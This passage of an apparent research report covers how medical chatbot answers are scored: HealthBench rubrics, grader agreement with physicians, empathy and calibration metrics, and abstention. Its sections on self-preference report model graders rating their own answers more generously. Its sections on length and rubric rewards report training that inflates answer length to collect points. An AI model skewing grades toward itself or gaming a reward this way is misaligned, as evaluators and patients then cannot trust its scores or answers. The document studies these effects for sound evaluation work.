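An answer can also score below zero. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician described a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure kept dropping after a bleed. The answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but didn't tell the clinician to call for emergency help. Because of that omission, it earned none of the 10 points on one criterion and lost 10 points on a negative criterion. It also earned none of the 8 points for the dose of a clotting factor, and its total was −3 out of 25.

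Implementations differ in how they treat negative scores. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises each answer's negative score to zero. The public version that Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documents lets single answers keep negative scores and raises only a negative final average to zero. If two answers scored −50% and 50%, the first method would give an average of 25% and the second 0%.

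This could affect published comparisons. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which makes a medical assistant called Dr. Info. They report that it scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and compare this with the 0.46 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. If they ran the code as printed and OpenAI applied the floor only to the average, part of Dr. Info's lead would come from the difference in how the scores were calculated.

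### What a single total hides

HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five "axes". Inspect Evals gives their shares:

| Axis | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness | 16% |
| Communication quality | 8% |
| Instruction following | 4% |

The communication quality axis covers whether an answer is clear, well organised and suited to its reader. No axis covers empathy, actionability or patient values. The accuracy axis includes signalling uncertainty, so a model's accuracy score reflects both whether its facts are right and whether it indicates when the evidence is weak.

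HealthBench also sorts its conversations into themes. About 18% concern adapting the answer to the reader's expertise, and 21% concern responding under uncertainty. These figures make communication look more prominent than it is, because answers in these themes can still earn most of their points for facts.

An answer can therefore earn a high total despite poor communication. If answer A kept its dense style but added a safer painkiller, a question about kidney disease and a sentence on dose, it would earn 24 of the 30 points, or 80%, and beat B by 20 points, although few patients could read it. In tests from November 2026, medical training raised a 31-billion-parameter model's total on HealthBench Hard from 23.0 to 41.9, while its communication score fell from 73.0 to 69.8.

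*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of a case's 30 criteria, which makes it harder to get a respectable score from a few easy points. But those ten could all be about medical facts, so this rule wouldn't keep the dense answer from getting credit either. Evaluators who care about readability would have to make a communication criterion compulsory or report communication separately.

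The total also depends on how many points each criterion carries. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set the weights by hand without a clear rationale. In the ibuprofen rubric, raising the points for acknowledging pain from 2 to 8 would cut B's score from 60% to 50%. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. That gives the drug warning a firmer basis, but a guideline on painkillers is unlikely to establish how many points a sympathetic sentence should earn.

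Other benchmarks always score communication. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses a model to write rubrics and instructs it to include at least one communication criterion in each. However, the intended readers are always health professionals, so answer A might pass. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has a separate five-level score for conversational quality, which covers brevity, clarity and neutral tone. A neutral tone means not judging the patient's choices, so an answer can be neutral without being warm.

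### Correcting for length

Human raters often prefer longer answers. Rubric scoring favors length even without such a preference, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion and lowers the score only if it meets a negative one.

OpenAI addressed this in HealthBench Professional (2026), a benchmark of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples are deliberate attempts to expose weaknesses. OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI built the benchmark and then tested its own models on it. The tasks are for clinicians, so the scores reveal little about answers to patients, but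 the length correction would work with any rubric:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the original score between 0 and 1, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. A 5,000-character answer that scores 0.60 loses 0.0000294 × 3,000 = 0.088, which leaves 0.512. Answers with fewer than 2,000 characters gain points. B has 205 characters, so its score would rise from 0.60 to 0.653.

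The correction changes the order of models. The scores are out of 100 and date from November 2026, and the models answered without extended reasoning. The correction for HealthBench Hard uses a larger c, 0.0000784.

| Model | Hard, original | Hard, adjusted | Professional, original | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model (31 billion parameters) | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
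| The same model before medical training | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

On HealthBench Hard, the medical model dropped from first place to third. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 1.3 points afterwards.

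Length is an even bigger problem when developers use a rubric as a training reward. The medical model's developers compared two such rewards in a version that reasons before it answers. For one, a grader marked each criterion separately and the points were added up. For the other, a grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Adding up points produced the higher original score on HealthBench Hard (56.2 against 50.5), but the answers grew to about twice the length. After adjustment for length, that version scored 3.8, and the version trained on overall ratings scored 31.9.

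The length penalty is crude because it deducts as much for a vital warning as for filler of the same length. On HealthBench Professional, though, the penalty for a 100-character sentence is only 0.3 points out of 100. In the ibuprofen rubric, a sentence that met a 5-point criterion would add almost 17 points, so the penalty would rarely discourage useful content.

The bonus for short answers is harder to defend. With it, a blank answer that met no criteria, positive or negative, would score 5.9 on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, not far below the 18.5 that one real model earned. A blank answer would usually score lower than this because many negative criteria penalise omissions. Evaluators could avoid the problem by adjusting scores only for answers longer than 2,000 characters.

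### How well graders match physicians

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It used GPT-4.1 as the grader, as the original benchmark did. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's marks on 3,000 examples with 6,200 marks from physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.71, almost exactly what OpenAI had reported.

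Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, which measure how accurately the grader identifies the criteria an answer met and the criteria it did not meet. Each score ranges from 0 to 1. Averaging them matters because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

A figure of 0.71 is less modest than it looks, because physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on about 22.5% of the cases they graded, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. OpenAI had found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

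Physicians disagreed most about criteria on seeking context (30%) and least about those on hedging (19%). The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty, but genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. Writing clearer test conversations might therefore improve agreement a little, although these features explained only about 3% of the variation.

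This validation covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation, so physicians' marks on the shared criteria are only indirect evidence that the grader judged the rest correctly.

Graders that perform similarly on the validation test can also produce different totals. Inspect Evals tried three small models as graders, found no significant difference in their agreement with physicians, and kept GPT-4o mini. With that grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5 on a sample of 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard, compared with 2 in OpenAI's paper. On the main benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored lower than in the paper, with 50.5 instead of 60. Sampling and settings may explain part of these gaps, but evaluators shouldn't rank models using scores from different graders.

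### Agreement on empathy and tone

Physicians' marks on HealthBench mostly concern content. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined judgments of empathy. Three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They used four sets of questions, 21 in total, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

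The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers agreed less with the experts. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the researchers compared its scores with the median of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than one expert's score.

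Experts agreed most on behaviour they could point to in the text. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the items where they agreed with each other. Most of the conversations were not medical, but the pattern suggests that graders will be more reliable on "says sorry that the person is in pain" than on "shows understanding".

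#### High scores for answers that people found cold

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It introduces a Japanese dataset of conversations between supporters and people with chronic illnesses. Several models each wrote a short dialogue for each of 100 situations from the dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the dialogues on seven five-point scales with written definitions, and three crowd workers rated each dialogue on the same scales.

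| Model that wrote the dialogue | Empathy (Gemini) | Empathy (people) | Sense of security (Gemini) | Sense of security (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek (32 billion parameters) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp, after training on the dataset | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow, after training on the dataset | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

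Gemini gave o3-pro full marks for empathy on all 100 dialogues and scored DeepSeek much lower. People rated the two equally for empathy and felt that DeepSeek's replies offered slightly more security.

She and her colleagues examined the dialogues where the scores differed most. The o3-pro replies were polite, accurate and constructive, and Gemini cited those qualities when asked to explain its scores. But the human raters wanted the supporter to recognise the patient's distress first. In one reply, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it, which some people would find discouraging.

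Part of the gap is statistical, because the average of three people's scores is seldom exactly 5. The human raters were also crowd workers rather than patients, and crowd workers matched experts least well in Kumar and colleagues' study. But lay people are the right judges of perceived empathy, so their disagreement with the grader matters even if an expert would have agreed with Gemini.

Gemini distinguished good dialogues from bad ones. Its empathy scores correlated with people's at 0.72 for DeepSeek's dialogues and at 0.46 to 0.61 for those from the two smaller models. No correlation could be calculated for o3-pro's dialogues because every score was 5. A grader like this could identify a poor model but couldn't help a developer choose between two good ones.

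#### Empathy for different patients

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, examined whether models show the same empathy to different patients. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote 156 short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis. The prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education, region of origin and illness. Both models then graded all the speeches from 1 to 3 on affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's perspective).

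Speeches about Alzheimer's disease scored highest for affective empathy, at 2.2 to 3.0 depending on the writer and grader, and those about chronic heart disease scored lowest, at 1.6 to 2.3. Patients with medical degrees received less affective empathy than those with a high school education. Scores did not differ significantly by sex or region.

Some findings depended on the grader. GPT-4o gave higher affective scores to speeches for children and older people than to those for middle-aged patients, but Claude's scores showed no significant age effect. The two graders' scores correlated at less than 0.5.

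Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o scored the speeches significantly higher than they did for every group of patients, while Claude's average scores did not differ significantly from theirs. The human raters found less affective empathy in speeches for African women than in those for European women, but neither model's scores showed this difference. This result comes from about ten speeches per group, with a p-value of 0.029, so it needs a larger study before anyone relies on it. If the result is confirmed, a model grader could miss the kind of unequal treatment that evaluators want to find.

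### Self-preference

GPT-4o's generous marks for its own speeches are an example of self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate its own answers compared with those of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on HealthBench by having 12 models each grade answers from all 12. The reference marks came from a majority vote of five large models from different developers instead of from physicians.

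GPT-5 favored its own answers over other models' by 4.6 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model favored its own by almost 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its own by 1.5 points, and the Llama models showed no clear self-preference. When an answer had failed a criterion by majority vote, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to pass it if the answer was its own.

The bias was stronger for negative criteria, and stronger for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. In a HealthBench total, the many criteria on facts dilute the bias on communication. A separate communication score lacks that dilution, so evaluators who report one should be especially careful about which model does the grading.

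Better-defined criteria reduce self-preference but don't remove it. Pombal and colleagues found it even on rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. On that test, a majority vote of five graders from different developers reduced but did not eliminate the bias. The researchers also suggest watching for criteria on which graders often disagree, since these tend to show more self-preference.

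A few points of grader bias could matter in the November 2026 comparison, where GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted lead over Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional was 1.3 points. That is much less than the bonus GPT-5 gave its own answers. The grader, GPT-5 mini, comes from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has shown that it favours GPT-5.6 Sol, but using a grader from another company would remove the doubt.

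### How wording changes the score

A grader's scores also depend on how evaluators define the quality being graded. In *The Biased Oracle*, the same speeches about heart disease scored 1.6 to 2.3 when the prompt defined affective empathy and 2.8 to 3.0 when it defined cognitive empathy.

Vague criteria can also give credit for the wrong thing. In Inspect Evals' worked example, a woman with diabetes says she is scared of needles, and one criterion gives 6 points for addressing her "needle phobia concerns". The answer earns all 6 points for stating that modern needles are very fine and that her healthcare team can teach her to inject, although it never acknowledges that she is afraid. It would have failed a criterion worded "recognises that the patient is frightened".

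Criteria with two parts cause a similar problem. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a user who demands a definitive cause for a headache but refuses to give any details. One criterion requires the response to answer the question and recommend professional advice. The assistant declined to name a cause but advised seeing a professional, and received all 5 points. Two separate criteria would have shown which part the response met.

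Instructions outside the criteria also affect scores. *PatientAgentBench* has its grader give 4 out of 5 for conversational quality if a conversation is too short to judge, so a chatbot that says very little could get a good score. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for value judgements. Specific wording should therefore help human graders too, though the need for value judgements explained only about 1% of the disagreement in their data.

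### The case for model graders

Model graders are useful mainly because they save physicians time. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 criteria. At one minute each, a physician would need 686 hours, or about 17 working weeks, to mark them all, and would have to repeat the work for every new version of the product. With a model grader, physicians only have to write the criteria once, and the model can apply them to each version.

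Grading by a model is also easier to repeat than grading by a human panel. Another team can run the same model with the same prompt and little random variation, but it can't recruit the same doctors in the same frame of mind. This works only while the model remains available, so a benchmark is safer with one that researchers can download and keep.

The marks for each rubric item are useful even when the total score isn't. If B scores 60%, its developers can see that it lost marks for not asking about kidney disease and not acknowledging the pain, and they can check whether the grader was right about both.

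*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports HealthBench totals and patient safety as separate scores. Giving more weight to safety in training improved the safety scores but lowered the HealthBench totals. A language model graded all the answers for safety, and clinicians checked a sample, agreeing with the model on 88.8% of it (kappa 0.73). Evaluators could check a model's empathy grades in the same way by having patients rate a sample of answers, including some that the model gave full marks.

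## Tests of whether stated confidence matches the facts

A grader can see whether a single answer expresses doubt, but to judge whether the model's confidence was justified, evaluators need many answers and must know which were right. They also have to separate four things that an answer to a patient may need to convey.

| What the answer may need to convey | Example for the ibuprofen question | In answer B? |
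|---|---|---|
| The chance of an outcome | How many people in 1,000 have kidney damage after taking both drugs for a month | Vaguely: "may harm your kidneys" |
| The quality of the medical evidence | Whether the warning comes from large studies or a few case reports | No |
| Missing facts about the patient | That kidney disease raises the risk, and the person hasn't said whether they have it | No |
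| The model's own reliability | How often the model is right about drug interactions | No |

"May harm your kidneys" means only that harm is possible. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, and "may" is probably no more precise. A reader could also take B's "may" to mean that researchers are unsure whether the drugs interact, or that the chatbot is unsure.

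A model can be highly confident that a risk is low. It might be 95% sure that kidney damage is rare, for example, so evaluators need to judge its confidence separately from the level of risk it states.

### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its statements prove right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives 90% confidence each time and gets seven right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy, so it looks overconfident. Ten answers are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

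Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. A program sorts the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and measures the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. It then averages the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the same model gives 60% confidence for ten more answers and gets six right, there is no gap between confidence and accuracy for those ten. Its ECE across all 20 answers is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

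The Brier score works on one answer at a time, without bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. Ten answers at that confidence, seven right and three wrong, score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Some papers add up the squared errors for every option in a multiple-choice question, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so readers should check which version a study used.

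#### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Here are three imaginary models that each get seven out of ten questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five answers (all right) and 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

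AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because a patient who gets a wrong answer sees the same confidence as one who gets a right answer. *CALIBER* (2026) recommends reporting AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for this reason.

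Real models can behave in much the same way. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Jais, a small Arabic-focused model, on 4,927 Arabic medical questions. It got 31% right, when guessing would get 24%. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a single number to make its confidence more realistic without changing its answers. ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.04, but AUROC was only 0.58. Nearly all the answers now had a confidence of around 30%, which was close to the model's overall accuracy but gave almost no help in judging whether a particular answer was right.

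Of the models that *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested on clinical questions, the smallest was poorly calibrated and the least accurate, but its confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that a low ECE can also hide a few dangerous mistakes. If a model gives 99% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 99 right, its ECE is zero, even if the one wrong answer is advice to double a dose.

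### Results on medical questions

Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. Average expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

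Calibration also varied by subject. Average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine. Each subject had only 100 questions, so part of that difference may be chance. Still, a model with a low overall ECE could often be confidently wrong in some subjects.

Newer models do better, at least on exams. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 172 questions from Spanish specialist exams. It got 99.4% right with an average confidence of 98.8%, and its ECE was about 0.015. Such a low ECE is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that is almost always right only has to state about 99% confidence every time.

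Diagnosing written cases was harder. Choosing from up to 18 possible diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol got 40 of 52 cases right (77%) with an average confidence of 81%, and its ECE rose to 0.074. Its AUROC was 0.87, so its confidence was a useful guide to which diagnoses to check. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from earlier medical studies that a model's reported certainty is a weak indicator of whether it is right. GPT-6 Sol's result suggests that this is no longer true of every model, although 52 cases is a small sample.

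Tests of older models on answers written for patients have found worse results. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, and that the models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study should be repeated with current ones.

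Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested. For GPT-4o, the scores differed only slightly, at 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence. Patients see an answer's wording but not these probabilities, so stated confidence is closer to what they have to rely on.

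### When the right answer is missing from the list

Exam questions always include the right answer, so a model never has to recognise that none of the options is right. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) changed this in a study of five models and 500 MedMCQA questions.

They first left the questions intact but added warnings of increasing strength, from a note that some details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. GPT-4o's average went from 90.9% with no warning to 89.5% with the strongest one. Mistral 7B stayed above 97%, although it got only half the questions right.

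Tahermazandarani and colleagues see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings were false, since the questions still contained all their details. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of questions correctly with no warning and stated 80.9% confidence, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse. Mistral's confidence was far too high with or without a warning.

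The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing the new option counted as abstaining, and every other choice was wrong.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 80% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 100% |
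| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 82.8% | 97% |

Which model is safest depends on the measure. GPT-5 ranked next to last on abstention and abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many confident errors because its confidence fell by about 12 points when the right answer was missing.

The researchers removed the correct answer and left the facts about the patient in place, although the study's subtitle mentions missing clinical information. The "insufficient information" option was therefore misleading, because a model that could identify the correct diagnosis had enough information, but that diagnosis was not among the choices.

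Clearer instructions may reduce these errors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might be present. On MedMCQA, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5 in the earlier test. On MedQA, they did so in 6% to 18% of cases. These models were also newer than GPT-5, so the improvement can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

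Newer models still have this problem. The rheumatology test by Madrid-García and colleagues included 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was right. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those cases.

### When facts about the patient are missing

People who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen often leave out facts that matter. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information needed for the answer. The ibuprofen question is underspecified because the answer depends on the person's kidneys, their other medicines and how long they plan to take the tablets. A model can answer confidently by assuming that all of these are normal, and nothing in its answer would show this assumption.

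Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete key patient details from medical exam questions. They compared four versions of each question: complete and incomplete, each with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option, which changed only the question's format, made the models much less certain, while deleting patient details had a smaller effect.

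Human annotators then judged that abstaining was right for 77.6% of a sample of the incomplete questions. The model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where they thought it should. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that it rarely abstains without need. But random abstentions would have been right about 78% of the time on these questions. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of just 49 questions and seven abstentions, five of them right, which would be too few to show much about whether the model abstains in the right places.

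#### Deleting half of a message

Multiple-choice tests can't show how a model handles missing information in an ordinary conversation. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, the rubric benchmark, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. The model passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, qualified its advice or asked a question, and failed if it gave a confident, definitive answer.

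Four models graded the replies. Based only on grades from other companies' models, the failure rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's failure rate was 14% when it graded itself.

Clinicians were stricter than the four model graders. On a sample of 50 replies, one independent clinician judged 52% appropriate and another 70%, while the graders accepted 66% to 84%. The two clinicians agreed on 74% of replies, with a kappa of only 0.47. Part of this disagreement may come from how the test cut the messages. Afrasyab checked the 33 different messages behind the sample and found that 24 stopped in the middle of a word, 14 were still answerable, and seven asked for something like rewriting a text, which didn't need medical caution. Deleting a chosen fact, such as a history of kidney disease, would make a cleaner test.

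#### The cost of abstaining

Withholding low-confidence answers also withholds some correct ones. Suppose a clinic accepted GPT-6 Sol's diagnoses only when the model's confidence was at least 90%. In Madrid-García and colleagues' test, the clinic would have accepted 23 of the 52 diagnoses, all of them correct, but held back 17 correct diagnoses along with the 12 wrong ones. A lower threshold would hold back fewer correct answers but let more errors through, and Boie and colleagues note that no single threshold suits every use.

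A model often helps a patient more by asking a question than by refusing to answer. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) argues that some bad health answers come from missing facts about the patient rather than gaps in the model's medical knowledge, and recommends finding out those facts before answering.

Models don't always ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) used general questions. Two people thought that at least 96% of the vague ones needed a clarifying question first, but Qwen3.5-27B asked one about 2% of the time. People seem willing to answer such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), users of a health chatbot designed to ask questions supplied clarifying details much more often than users of an ordinary one.

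### Putting a known probability into words

To test how models express a probability they already have, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (July 2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models probabilities and asked them to describe these in words. Each case included 100 estimates of the same risk, such as the chance that a patient has cancer, presented as if another program had calculated them.

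The models had to choose one phrase from each of two lists:

- Seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The right choice depends on how high the estimates are.
- Seven phrases for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The right choice depends on how closely the estimates agree.

The researchers used 100 combinations of likelihood and uncertainty in six contexts, including cancer, drug allergy, floods and restaurants. They repeated each request ten times at each of ten values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

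The consistency score measures how often a model used the same phrase for the same input. The calibration score measures whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, with points deducted for phrases the model never used. This is different from what ECE measures. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Consistency | Calibration for likelihood | Calibration for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
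| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | below 0.80 for likelihood | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| All nine models | mostly above 0.80 for likelihood | mostly low | 0.07 to below 0.40 |

Most of the models reliably chose the same phrase, but often a poor one. GPT-5.4 was very good at expressing likelihood. Its phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the ranges experts assign to them, while most other models were off by 24 to 41 points. When expressing uncertainty, even GPT-5.4 kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however closely the estimates agreed. Giving the models the key statistics directly didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic.

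The test's design partly explains the low uncertainty scores. With the settings that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the estimates never exceeded about 7 percentage points. No case was uncertain enough to justify "completely uncertain", but a model that avoided the phrase lost points. When the researchers scored the same choices against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score.

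Seven of the nine models were small or medium-sized open models, so the results apply mainly to that kind. The lowest probability tested was about 5%, but many serious side effects are much rarer. A patient deciding whether to take ibuprofen needs to know whether "may" means one person in 20 or one in 2,000, and the study doesn't test whether models can express that difference.

### Why long answers are harder to score

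A multiple-choice answer makes one claim, which is right or wrong. B is only three sentences long but makes three claims: that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that it may harm the kidneys and, by implication, that acetaminophen is a better first choice. If a model gave B "90% confidence", it wouldn't be clear which claim the figure described. If each claim had a 90% chance of being right, and the claims were independent, the chance that all three were right would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

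Evaluators can split an answer into claims and score the confidence of each. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) does this but leaves claims that depend on each other for future work. Such claims are common in medical advice. For example, if B were wrong about the kidneys, its advice to try acetaminophen first would be less justified.

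It can also be unclear what a hedge applies to. "Ibuprofen may cause severe kidney damage" could express doubt about whether damage will happen or about how severe it will be. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used a language model to find hedges about particular findings in X-ray reports. The model occasionally picked out phrases about a problem's onset, measurement or severity rather than phrases expressing doubt about the finding itself.

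The hardest problem is that evaluators have no reference standard for how much doubt an answer should express. They can check whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, but Afrasyab's two clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was cautious enough. ECE avoids this problem by comparing confidence with results, but a single piece of advice to one patient may have no result to compare it with.

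### Counting hedges

The easiest way to score uncertainty in a long answer is to count words such as "may" and "possibly". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compiled a list of 536 such terms for medical notes. Three reviewers judged that 386 make a statement less certain, 46 make it more certain and 104 do neither. "Likely" and "maybe" are both in the less certain group, although a 90% chance and a 30% chance are very different to a patient.

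A count also ignores whether the hedges are in the right place. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 4 | 10 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 16 | 40 |
| Right answers without a hedge | 64 | 40 |
| Total hedged | 32 | 50 |
| Yule's Y | 0.6 | 0 |

Model 2 would score higher on a count of hedges, but it hedges half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so its hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong. Yule's Y measures the association between hedging and wrong answers. It is 1 when a model hedges all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, 0 when hedging is unrelated to correctness, as with Model 2, and −1 when the model hedges all its right answers and none of its wrong ones.

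Ulmer and colleagues used Yule's Y to compare hedged answers with firmly worded ones from six commercial models on 250 trivia questions. Scores covered almost the whole range and, on the same questions, changed with the role the model had to play, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. The models are now old and the questions weren't medical, but the result suggests that evaluators should test hedging with the instructions a health chatbot uses in practice.

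Training can make models sound too confident or too cautious. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models, the programs that score answers during training, gave lower scores to hedged statements than to plain ones. If a developer tried to correct this by rewarding hedges, the model could learn to add "possibly" to every sentence, because that is easier than working out which sentences are doubtful.

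### A fairer criterion

Here is a version of B with blanket caution: "Ibuprofen might possibly raise blood pressure and could perhaps affect the kidneys. Acetaminophen may be an option for some people. Everyone is different, so it might be best to ask a professional."

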